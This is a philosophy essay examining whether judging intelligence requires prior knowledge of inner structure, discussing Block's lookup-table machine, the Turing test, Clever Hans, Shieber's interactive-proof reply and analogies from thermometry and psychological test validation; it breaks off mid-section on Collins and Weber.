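# Must we know in advance which inner structures make a system intelligent?

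## Why look inside a system to decide whether it is intelligent?

People usually decide whether something can think by watching what it does. Many philosophers hold that behaviour alone is not enough to decide this, because very different inner processes can produce the same behaviour and only some of them amount to thinking. The philosopher Ned Block named this view psychologism. Anyone who looks inside a system for intelligence seems to need to know beforehand what to look for, yet most of what people know about the inner workings of minds comes from humans and animals that they had already judged intelligent by their behaviour.

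"Intelligence" has a broader meaning in this debate than in "intelligence test". Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses it to mean having thought or reason at all. In this sense, a slow student and a brilliant one are both intelligent, and a toaster is not.

### Judging by conversation

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging intelligence by behaviour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and sends them typed questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. In the version most people now know as the Turing test,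 the judge talks to a machine and a person and has to say which is the person.

Typing hides the players' voices and looks, so a machine is not disadvantaged by lacking a human body. The questions can cover almost any subject, and Turing's examples include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. He compared the game to an oral examination that tests whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He granted that a machine might fail because it thinks quite differently from a person, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine did well. Passing would then be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

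Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Machines now do much better than that. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes in which an interrogator exchanged messages with both a person and a machine. Some of the machines were large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. When one of them, GPT-4.5, was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators took it for the human in 73 per cent of its games. With only a minimal prompt to pass as human, the same model managed 36 per cent. The instructions about persona are unlikely to have doubled the model's ability to think. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and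 they explained their verdicts by style and the flow of the conversation far more often than by knowledge or reasoning. In UC San Diego's news release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

The experiment also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, which interrogators took for the human in 23 per cent of its games. GPT-4o, a language model run without a persona, did no better, at 21 per cent. ELIZA simply looks for keywords in what the user types and sends back a stock reply, so any sentence with "father" in it may prompt a question about the user's father. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block recalls a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum, where he was a referee and five of ten judges classified a variant of ELIZA as human.

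Gullible judges might be only a fault in the measuring instrument, and Block repairs that fault before he attacks the idea behind the test. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge's opinion. He then separates several things that "behaviour" can cover. A system's actual behaviour is what it happens to do, and a lucky guesser may do well once. Its disposition is what it would do, which one can write as a long list of conditionals:

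- if input $i_1$ occurs, it produces output $o_1$;
- if input $i_2$ occurs, it produces output $o_2$; and so on.

Requiring an intelligent being to have a disposition to speak sensibly is still too strict. A clever prisoner who pretends to be stupid has no such disposition, and neither does someone who is completely paralysed, but both have the capacity. To describe a capacity, one adds an internal state to each conditional: if the system is in state $s$ and input $i$ occurs, it produces output $o$. Here $s$ would include a wish to be understood for the prisoner and working muscles for the paralysed person.

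The process is whatever happens between the input and the output. One child may answer "seven times eight" from a memorised table and another by adding up eights, and the answer alone does not show which method each child used.

The repaired definition is roughly that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. It allows for paralysis and pretence, and it no longer depends on how easily a judge is fooled. It also keeps the central idea of behaviourism, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, emphasised the outward side of thought and dismissed inner experience and sometimes inner procedure. Under this definition, any inner process will do if it produces sensible replies.

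### The string-searching machine

Block objects by describing an imaginary machine that meets this definition but plainly does not think. He starts with all the strings of sentences that a human typist could type in an hour or less. English has a finite number of words and a typist has a top speed, so the number of these strings is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. Nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the first speaker asked for it. To make the conversations convincing, the programmers may imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would reply.

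The programmers store the surviving strings on tape, and from then on the machine has very little to do:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one of them at random and types out its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and types out its fourth sentence. It goes on in this way until the hour is up.

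Block also describes a tree version. The programmers write one reply under each possible opening remark. They then list below that reply everything the interrogator might say next, with one reply to each, and so on. A conversation is a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom.

The machine, which philosophers often call Blockhead, gives a sensible answer to whatever the interrogator types, so it has the capacity that the definition requires. But someone else worked out every answer before the conversation began. Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster or, in his later account, a jukebox.

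Nobody could build it. Block takes from the psychologist George Miller an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He then assumes, "utterly arbitrarily" by his own account, that $10^{15}$ of these also make sense. An hour's test might use 100 such sentences, and each of the 100 places could hold any of the $10^{15}$, so the number of strings is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}.$$

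That is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The arbitrary assumption hardly affects the conclusion, since with only $10^{10}$ meaningful sentences the total would still be $10^{1000}$. The tree needs far less space, because the programmers write just one reply to each remark and only the interrogator's fifty sentences vary freely, but on Block's figures it still has $10^{750}$ paths.

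This does not refute the argument, because Block needs the machine only to be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. He is arguing against a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every conceivable case. No imaginable universe contains a married bachelor, for example, whatever its laws of physics. Likewise, if intelligence were simply the capacity to converse sensibly, no imaginable universe could contain an unintelligent thing with that capacity. Block has described such a thing, and he concludes that the definition is false.

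Block's argument rules out only the idea that conversing well is the same thing as thinking. It does not make it likely that any real system that converses well lacks thought, and a long, searching conversation may still be very good evidence of thought.

Psychologism is the claim that two systems could be alike in everything they do, would do and could do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently. Block can hold this view and still allow that some thinkers work differently from humans. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and enjoy human films, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. He says it would be crude human chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent for that reason. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing, such as the machine's,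 cannot produce intelligent behaviour.

### Clever Hans

Right answers can come from the wrong process in real life too. In 1904 a horse called Hans was famous in Berlin for doing arithmetic, reading and telling the time. He answered mostly by tapping a hoof. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent years teaching him the way children are taught in school, but Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and reported finding none.

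The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether the horse could still answer questions when nobody present knew the answer. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that when Hans was shown cards with numbers on them, 98 per cent of his answers were right if the questioner had seen the card, and 8 per cent if nobody had. In another series, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the problems knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31.

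Hans was evidently getting help, and Pfungst next investigated which sense it came through. He fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner unintentionally jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could cause wrong answers by holding back this movement, and he could make the horse stop at any number by jerking his head on purpose.

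*Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) uses the story to argue that how a task is carried out matters to whether the performer is intelligent. The story supports that claim but does not establish psychologism, because Pfungst found his answer without looking inside the horse. He varied the circumstances until two explanations predicted different behaviour. Hans would need a questioner who knew the sum if he was watching for a signal, but not if he could add. A behaviourist could accept every result and say that Hans had never had the capacity to add. Block's machine differs from Hans because its programmers have prepared for every remark, so no change of questions within the hour would expose it.

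The case for looking inside is therefore weaker in practice than Block's argument makes it in principle, because some test of behaviour may well reveal the process a real system uses. But somebody has to think of the test, and thirteen men watching Hans had not done so. Knowledge of how a system works inside can suggest which tests to try. Hans lost his reputation for arithmetic, but Pfungst's figures for cards and sums do not settle whether an animal that picks up signals too small for a circus manager to notice has some intelligence of its own.

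### What would have to be known in advance?

If the inside of a system does matter, investigators have to say which of its features count and how they could know. Grzankowski points out that with children and crows, people never have to rely on behaviour alone, because they also know that these creatures share an evolutionary history with human adults and have brains that resemble adult human brains in important ways. A language model has no such history and no brain. Investigators can study its insides, but they have to decide what in them would be a sign of thought. If the only reason to pick out a structure is that it accompanies behaviour people already count as intelligent, the structure may seem to add no evidence of its own, which is the circularity objection.

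How serious the problem is depends on what "known in advance" means. On the most demanding reading, investigators would need a full definition of intelligence, a set of conditions that every intelligent thing meets and nothing else does. Neither Block nor Grzankowski offers one, and if a search required it, nobody could begin. But other subjects did not start with a full definition of what they studied. Block distinguishes the definition of a word from an account of the thing. Any English speaker can say that water is the colourless, tasteless liquid in lakes and oceans, but it took empirical research to find out that water is H₂O. To make that discovery, chemists had to collect samples of water before they knew its formula.

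Ruling out a few clear cases takes much less knowledge than saying which inner structures make a system intelligent. Someone may be sure that looking up stored replies is not thinking, even if they can't say what thinking is. Block's argument needs only an exclusion like this, although a critic can still ask why he is so sure.

Investigators might also need only a criterion that they fix before running a particular test. Pfungst states his in the account of his method, before the results. Hans could think for himself if he answered correctly when the questioner did not know the answer, and probably depended on some signal if he failed. To set this criterion, Pfungst needed only two explanations that predicted different results, not a theory of the horse's mind. But the reliability of such a criterion depends on how well the investigator understands what else might produce a pass. When Pfungst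 asked Hans which days of the week certain dates fell on, the horse got 4 of 14 right, more than expected from guessing, but his keeper was standing by and happened to know the answers to those four.

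## Can a system be ruled out before we know what intelligence requires?

Block's argument depends on his being able to deny that the string-searching machine thinks, even though he does not say what thinking is. He defends this with a comparison. Suppose someone proposes a definition of "life" that turns out to include paper clips. Anyone can reject the definition by pointing this out, even without a detailed account of life to replace it. In the same way, he says, one can reject the idea that intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly by describing one thing that has the capacity but no intelligence.

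People are sure that paper clips aren't alive, though, because they already know a good deal about living things, such as that they feed, grow and reproduce. This knowledge is far from a definition, and it doesn't settle harder cases such as viruses. The comparison is also imperfect, because everything the machine types suggests thought, while nothing about a paper clip suggests life. The reason for calling the machine unintelligent therefore has to come from how it works or where it came from.

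### The chess player

A critic might say that Block is changing the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about a system's inside, when people normally judge intelligence by how something responds. Block answers with a story about Jones, who plays two of the world's best chess players at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies the first player's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second player's reply in his game against the first, and so on. He looks like a genius until someone learns his method, which he found in a comic book. People who then withdraw their praise have not changed what they mean by "intelligent". Block says they already accepted that a performance is misleading to the degree that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence.

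The story shows that people care how a performance comes about. It is less useful for showing that two systems with identical capacities could differ in intelligence, because Jones does not have a grandmaster's capacities. With only one opponent, he would have no moves to copy. A behaviourist can therefore treat him like Clever Hans, as a performer who could do less than he seemed to. Block's machine, within its hour, can do everything it seems to. Block makes a similar distinction when he compares the machine to a two-way radio. Both pass on remarks that somebody else thought of, but the machine's programmers, unlike the person at the other end of a radio, never hear the question.

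### Martians and "richness"

Block describes the differences between his intelligent Martians and humans as engineering choices. For example, someone designing a machine to draw conclusions from English sentences could write rules that work on English directly. Or the machine could first translate each sentence into an artificial language that makes its logical form obvious, which simplifies the rules but adds the work of translation. Humans and Martians might differ by a long series of choices like this.

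A sceptic can still ask why the string-searching machine is not just another design. Perhaps it lacks intelligence but has "shmintelligence", which humans lack, and we have no grounds for calling either one better. Block replies that he objects to the machine because it lacks the "richness" of information processing that intelligence requires, not merely because it is different. He suggests that this richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he wishes he could say more.

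This answers the charge of chauvinism but does little to justify excluding the machine, because until someone says what richness is, the word mostly names whatever the machine lacks.

### Where does the verdict come from?

One possible justification is that somebody else did the machine's thinking. If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that very conversation. But Block thinks that if designers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped produce it. In an online comment, NedBlock (2010) again stressed that the intelligent programmers had anticipated anything the judge could say.

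But a footnote to the original paper shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Block imagines the same machine coming into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers, and says it would be just as unintelligent because its processing would still be "of the most elementary sort".

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, examines the programmers' role by changing where the stored replies come from. He begins with an actor who plays Aunt Bertha live over a text link, which is plainly cheating. Next, a crowd of actors prepares one reply to each remark the judge might make, and a machine plays back the one that fits. Then the actors work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded replies for the whole hour-long test before it begins. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge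 stops talking to the actors and starts talking to a machine, so he concludes that a table written by people transmits their replies to the judge after a long delay.

McDermott then supposes that scientists have a computer program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. A computer running for an hour can pass through only a finite number of states, so an automatic procedure could in principle turn the program into a table of everything it might do in that time. He argues that anyone who grants beliefs to the original program should also grant them to the table, because the table is the same program in an optimised form. A defender of Block could reply that the procedure has to work out what the model would say at every point, and that any thinking happens then, as it did with the actors. Even so, someone who found such a table and knew nothing of its origin could not deny its intelligence by crediting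 the programmers, and would have to explain why looking up responses does not count as intelligence.

The verdict that the string-searching machine lacks intelligence may be just an intuition, and intuitions about strange mechanisms are easily misled. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, argue this about another of Block's thought experiments, in which the people of China control a robot by telephone, each doing the job of one brain cell. Many readers feel sure that this system has no mind, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson attribute that feeling to the system's size. An intelligent microbe travelling through a human brain would see only simple signals going back and forth, and it might also decide that nothing there was thinking. McDermott suspects that people make a similar mistake about the string-searching machine because they concentrate on the small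 search program and forget the enormous table.

Block accepts that such intuitions need checking, and he traces his own to the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing. Giving this reason is better than offering a bare intuition, because other people can argue with it. For example, they can ask whether he means that each step is simple or that the whole system is, since each step in a brain may be simple too.

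Block might also be relying on some hidden knowledge of the right structure. This suspicion is strongest when he considers whether he would call his machine intelligent if humans turned out to process information exactly as it does. He is not sure, though he would have to if "intelligence" means whatever kind of processing humans have. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would then exist and still be an atheist. Block is likewise confident that humans do not converse by searching stored strings, and he cites common sense and experiments in cognitive psychology.

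Block takes a firmer line in a footnote. Tigers might turn out to be robots, but they could not turn out to be ideas, because an idea does not meet even the minimum description of a tiger. He would argue that string-searchers likewise fall below the minimum for intelligence, which suggests that even humans would fail if they worked that way. So Block does know something in advance, either about how humans don't work or about what the word "intelligence" allows, but this is far less than a description of the structure that makes a system intelligent.

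### Is the fault in what the machine says?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but blames its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting love poetry that another man whispers to him, because the machine also answers only as its programmers told it to. Ben-Yami concludes that Block's example actually supports a version of behaviourism. He sides with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that there may be chaos inside as far as psychology is concerned.

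Whether this is a good reply depends on what counts as behaviour. In everyday speech, reciting a line and answering a question are different behaviours. But Block's definition counts only what a system would produce in response to each possible input, so a suitor with a perfect prompter could match a real poet. Telling them apart requires finding out where the words come from, which is a fact about how the behaviour is produced. The machine made by cosmic accident is an even harder case for Ben-Yami's comparison. Nobody told it what to say, so if it is also unintelligent, the reason can't be that it is reciting someone else's lines.

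A behaviourist might instead object that the machine's output differs from a person's because it runs out of replies after an hour. Block answers that people run out too, only later, since few could keep up a test for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred. The programmers could match any such limit by storing longer conversations. The behaviourist may then say that people could go on for ever if one ignored death, boredom and the limits of memory. Block welcomes this reply because ignoring those things while keeping the ability to use language requires dividing the mind into parts such as memory, motivation and language processing, and behaviourists were supposed to do without a theory of that kind.

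### The explosion of search

If the trouble is how the machine works, a general description of the trouble would help. The artificial intelligence researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the "exponential explosion of search", in which each extra step multiplies the work. If each step multiplies the work by ten, three steps multiply it by a thousand. At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett urged this idea on Block as a way to repair the behaviourist definition. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that averts such an explosion. Martians could meet this condition as easily as humans. The string-searching machine seems to fail it, because every further remark multiplies the number of conversations it has to store.

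Block points out that anyone who accepts the repair has accepted psychologism, since the new condition is about processing. This seems right, and for his main claim it is all he needs. But he also doubts that the condition separates the right cases, because "avert" could mean either of two things:

- **Postponing the explosion.** The method would become unaffordable eventually, but not within the length of the test. Then a reduced version of his machine might count as intelligent. The programmers could limit the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, imitate the lapses of attention that real people show, and add some of ELIZA's tricks.
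- **Avoiding the explosion altogether.** Then humans might not count as intelligent, because human thinking may also rely on methods that would explode if the task were long enough.

McDermott thinks that people who talk of tricks have not taken into account how large the table would be. He limits the judge to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of common words, and still estimates about $10^{367}$ possible inputs at a single turn. A programmer could save some space by storing the judge's name in one place instead of writing a separate branch for every name, but savings like this make no serious difference. To shrink the table enough, the programmer would have to solve hard problems about how to represent knowledge and keep track of a topic, and it would then be much less obvious that the program was unintelligent.

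The worry about humans is more serious, but it counts only against requiring a system to avoid explosive methods entirely. A much weaker requirement is possible, for instance that everything the system stores must fit inside the universe.

Block also objects that the condition was invented to exclude his example, and that other unintelligent systems would satisfy it. He imagines a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It calculates how light from a screen would affect them, and so which keys you would press. To simulate another hour, it solves the same equations again, so there need be no combinatorial explosion. Block says that when the machine simulates you doing philosophy, it is only computing the paths of particles. Other versions simulate your neurons or use a theory of your psychology.

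To make this more convincing, he replaces the computer that uses the theory of your psychology with a tiny person. This person knows only Chinese and has a manual in Chinese that describes how your mind works. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the person uses the manual to work out that the robot should make the sound "Heraclitus". The robot gives the answer you would give, but the person inside understands neither the question nor the reply.

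These cases are much less persuasive than the string-searching machine. Recalculating the state of every neuron is hardly elementary processing, and what the tiny person fails to understand may not settle what the whole robot understands. Block says only that the simulators are "arguably" unintelligent, and he later said that this claim went too far, according to Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). People who agree at once about stored conversations can disagree about simulated neurons, and they would need a theory of what thinking requires to settle that disagreement.

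### Excluding a table from the outside

Shieber, a computer scientist, grants that an unintelligent lookup machine is logically possible, but argues that a conversation can show, almost beyond doubt, that a real system is not one. He also thinks the ban on explosions has a principled basis. Block's machine needs an explosive amount of storage because it memorises its answers, so limiting storage is a precise way to rule out memorisation.

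Shieber's model is the interactive proof, a technique from theoretical computer science in which one party convinces another of something by answering randomly chosen questions. A few right answers might be luck, but the chance of being fooled shrinks rapidly with more questions. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a board with a red region of unknown size. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the red, the region is very unlikely to cover less than half the board.

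Suppose a system counts as having a general capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks. A judge tries $k$ sequences at random and passes the system if it does well on more than three quarters of them. The probability that a system without the capacity passes is then less than

$$e^{-k/16}.$$

For 100 sequences this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in $10^{27}$.

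A machine that had memorised its replies would therefore need to have stored replies to about half of everything the judge might have said, not just to the questions that came up. The number of possible conversations doubles with each added bit of information, meaning each choice between two equally likely options. Shieber estimates very generously that the universe can store at most $10^{200}$ bits, which about 670 doublings would exceed. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so this takes about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. If the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, the test would still need only about 800 words.

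Block had suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that, according to work on quantum gravity, any region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter can be divided.

This argument is very strong against a complete table but weaker against an incomplete one, because the calculation is based on a judge who picks from the whole range of possible remarks. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment mostly made small talk, and a table of replies to likely small talk could be far smaller than a complete one. Shieber notes that a judge who keeps to subjects the programmers have prepared for learns nothing about a machine's general capacity.

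He also describes a six-line program that could pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with his grandmasters. The program stores almost nothing, so a limit on storage would not exclude it. The judges would have to make sure that it could not communicate with anyone else, much as Pfungst had to keep people who knew the answer away from Hans.

Shieber says he has shown only that Block's argument against the test fails, and that some other argument might succeed. To conclude that a system is intelligent because it converses well and is not a table, we must still assume that compact storage and good conversation are enough for intelligence.

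It is sensible to guess that many programs that can say so much with so little storage contain representations (inner states that stand for things and that the program uses because they do) and some general ability to reason. One might defend that premise with this guess, but a program's size does not reveal which representations it has, how it uses them, or which of them matter for thought.

Exclusion therefore refutes the definition Block was attacking, but it cannot easily become a method for finding intelligence. Block doubts that all intelligent systems share a single kind of processing, and by the end of his paper he also doubts that the unintelligent systems that could pass the test have anything interesting in common. If he is right on both points, nobody could describe intelligence by ruling out bad processes one at a time. An investigator who finds no table of stored conversations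 in a language model has one less reason to deny that it thinks, but has not yet learnt what would indicate that it does.

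## Is it circular to find the relevant structure through behaviour?

To find out what would indicate thought in a machine, scientists could study what happens inside people who are reasoning and then look for the same thing elsewhere. According to the circularity objection, this route only leads back to the evidence it started from. In full, the objection goes like this:

1. People credit humans and some other animals with minds because of how they behave.
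2. Scientists look inside these creatures and find a structure, S, that accompanies the behaviour.
3. They call S the mark of a mind, and their only reason is that it accompanies this behaviour.
4. So if a machine behaves in the same way, finding S in it adds nothing to the evidence of its behaviour.
5. And if the machine lacks S, that proves nothing, because a mind unlike ours could work without it.

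S could be a short-term store that holds one result while the system works on the next step of a problem. If both conclusions are right, a researcher who searches a machine for such a store is wasting her time.

### Two circles and a biased sample

People who call this reasoning circular may have different faults in mind. One is a circular definition. If "intelligent" means "having S", and S is "the structure that intelligent things have", nobody can use the two definitions to find out what is intelligent. Block points out a similar circle in one possible repair to the Turing test, where the judge says whether each player is as intelligent as an average human instead of saying which player is the machine. A definition of intelligence based on this test would depend on the judge's own idea of intelligence. Researchers can avoid the problem by presenting the link between intelligence and S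 as a discovery that later research might overturn, rather than as a definition.

An argument can also be circular by relying on its own conclusion. Suppose a researcher says that a machine has a mind because it has S, and that S must be a mark of mind because this machine has it. She has given no reason for either claim. But if she trusts S because of what she found in people, her reasons don't depend on whether the machine has a mind, even though she used behaviour to choose which creatures to study.

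*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) describes a less obvious circle in how people treat what AI systems write about their own inner states. People decide beforehand that these reports are worthless because the systems are just machines. That decision affects which experiments they design and how they interpret the results, which they then cite to support it. A search for S would have the same fault if researchers dismissed every trace of it in a machine as a coincidence.

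A biased sample is a different problem from circularity. If you had only ever opened wind-up watches, you might conclude that a timekeeper must contain a spring, which is wrong because sundials have none. Similarly, the only creatures that everyone agrees have minds are humans and animals fairly close to us, so features that happen to be common in this group may look essential. Scientists who took the mammal brain as their standard made this kind of mistake about birds.

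The claim that a missing S proves nothing rests on this bias in the sample. The claim that finding S adds nothing depends on the assumption that what people learn through behaviour can never correct a judgement based on behaviour. But chemists and instrument makers have often made what look like very similar corrections.

### Gold and fool's gold

Block answers the charge that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent" partly by using a theory of meaning that he credits to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. People learnt to use the word "gold" from samples, which were mostly yellow, heavy and shiny. On this theory, the word refers to whatever kind of stuff most of the samples belong to, even if nobody yet knows what makes it that kind, and not to anything yellow, heavy and shiny. Chemists later found that gold is the element with 79 protons in each atom, which meant that some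 of the samples were not gold but iron pyrites, or fool's gold. Rejecting those samples did not change the meaning of the word.

If "mind" works in the same way, behaviour only supplies the samples. Scientists then find out what most of the samples have in common, and something that behaves perfectly may turn out to lack it. That is a good reply to the claim that S can never add anything. A chemical test developed by studying yellow lumps can show that one yellow lump isn't gold, but it couldn't show that most of the original samples weren't gold, because those samples settle what "gold" refers to. Likewise, if scientists concluded that most people lack the mark of a mind, they would probably have picked the wrong mark.

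Minds may not be enough like gold for the reply to go further. The samples of gold shared one hidden nature, but things that share a name sometimes don't. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and people kept calling both jade. If human processing were the hidden nature of intelligence, Block's Martians would only seem intelligent, as fool's gold only seems to be gold. But intelligence may be more like jade, in which case humans and Martians could both be intelligent despite their different processing.

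The human samples also have too much in common. People share nerve cells, warm blood and a long childhood as well as ways of processing information, and we cannot tell from the samples alone which of these matters. Gold's number of protons helps explain why it conducts electricity and resists acid, while the fact that many samples came from river beds explains neither. So researchers who propose S as a mark of mind need some account of what S does for the system that has it, as well as evidence that it is there.

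### Thermometers without a standard

The philosopher Hasok Chang has studied how scientists improved thermometers when they had no reliable temperatures to check them against. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on his book of the same name, lays out the difficulty. Nobody can observe temperature directly as a number, so scientists infer it from something they can observe, such as the height $h$ of a column of mercury. For this they need a rule,

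$$T = f(h),$$

that turns heights into temperatures. But to test the rule they would have to know the temperatures already.

Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings, even when their makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on each one and divided the space between them into a hundred equal degrees. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

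In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a test of which thermometer liquid measured temperature correctly. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, expecting the mixture to be halfway between the two, at 40 degrees on his scale, where water boiled at 80. The mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6, while the alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption, and checking it would have required a thermometer already known to be right.

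The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a weaker requirement, that thermometers of the same type must agree with each other if that type is accurate. In his results from 1847, mercury thermometers failed this test. At 350 degrees on the air thermometer, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers, which show temperature by the pressure of trapped air, passed. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and up to about 340 degrees they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

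Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that this proved only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. Regnault needed no theory of heat, but he had to assume that a thing cannot have two temperatures in the same situation. He even used a mercury thermometer, despite its faults, in his air apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. NYU's notes defend this on the grounds that the tubes held little air and that mercury thermometers worked well enough at low temperatures.

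Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As NYU's *Inventing Temperature* explains it, investigators start with a standard they may suspect is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and can then use the new standard to correct the old one. Chang compares this to his scratched glasses, which are good enough to let him see their scratches. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted early instruments because these roughly agreed with touch. Later they used the instruments to show where touch goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports that Chang and another philosopher, Bas van Fraassen, regard such a circle as harmless, since it looks like a fault only to someone who insists on starting without assumptions.

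In a search for minds, behaviour would play the role that touch played in the development of the thermometer. Researchers would accept a structure S because it roughly agrees with behaviour in clear cases, then use it to correct judgements in unclear ones. The history of the thermometer shows that this method can work, but not that it will work for minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, measurements can agree because they share a bias. If all studies of S used human volunteers, their results could agree perfectly and still reflect something peculiar to humans.

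Regnault also had some luck, because his test could not have chosen between types of thermometer that were each consistent but contradicted one another. When he tried a different gas, the readings did drift almost 3 degrees from those of the air thermometer. He could at least assume that there was one temperature to find, but nobody has shown that having a mind is a single property on which all good measures must agree.

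### Tests that overruled the teachers

Measures of what people can sense or do raise the same difficulty as thermometers. In *Sensory Measurements*, Chang and Barwich (2015) argue this for tests of smell, and they think repeated correction is the answer there too. Psychologists had worked out a similar answer much earlier.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, ask how anyone can know that a test measures a hidden quality, such as anxiety, when there is no perfect measure to compare it with. They propose making many predictions from a theory of the quality and checking how many come true. In an invented example, students' test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The test could be measuring either proneness to anxiety or academic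 ambition. The scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45) and with another anxiety scale (0.68), and patients with anxiety score higher than other groups. The scores are almost unrelated to social class or career plans, which counts against ambition. Together, these results make a good case that the test measures proneness to anxiety, though none is decisive alone.

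Researchers can eventually come to trust a test over the standard they first used to judge it. Psychologists valued Alfred Binet's early intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions, and would have dropped it otherwise. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists trusted the test and asked what had misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect and compare it to the way people came to trust thermometers over touch. Binet's scale measures how clever children are, not whether they think at all, but the same reasoning about evidence applies to both questions.

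The comparison makes the intelligence test look somewhat better supported than it is. People came to prefer the thermometer to touch because it revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as the steady melting points of materials, and because physicists later explained how heat makes mercury expand. A familiar test can still be wrong when it disagrees with teachers. We should trust it over them only if its further predictions succeed, and psychologists often don't check these. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have carried out Cronbach and Meehl's programme, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

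Researchers in such a programme might predict that the short-term store develops as children learn to solve problems in several steps, and that loading it with other work makes them fail at those problems. They would also expect it to have little to do with how fluently a child talks. If most of these predictions came true, they would have reasons to trust S that go well beyond the behaviour that first drew their attention to it.

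Cronbach and Meehl admit that a failed prediction is hard to interpret. If two tests that should agree do not, either test may be faulty, or the idea of the quality they are meant to measure may be wrong.

### A detector that nobody can check

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks this difficulty can be severe even in physics. His main example is the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he was detecting them about seven times a day with a large aluminium bar. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a teaching handout on Collins's work, six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and even his critics found fault with five of them.

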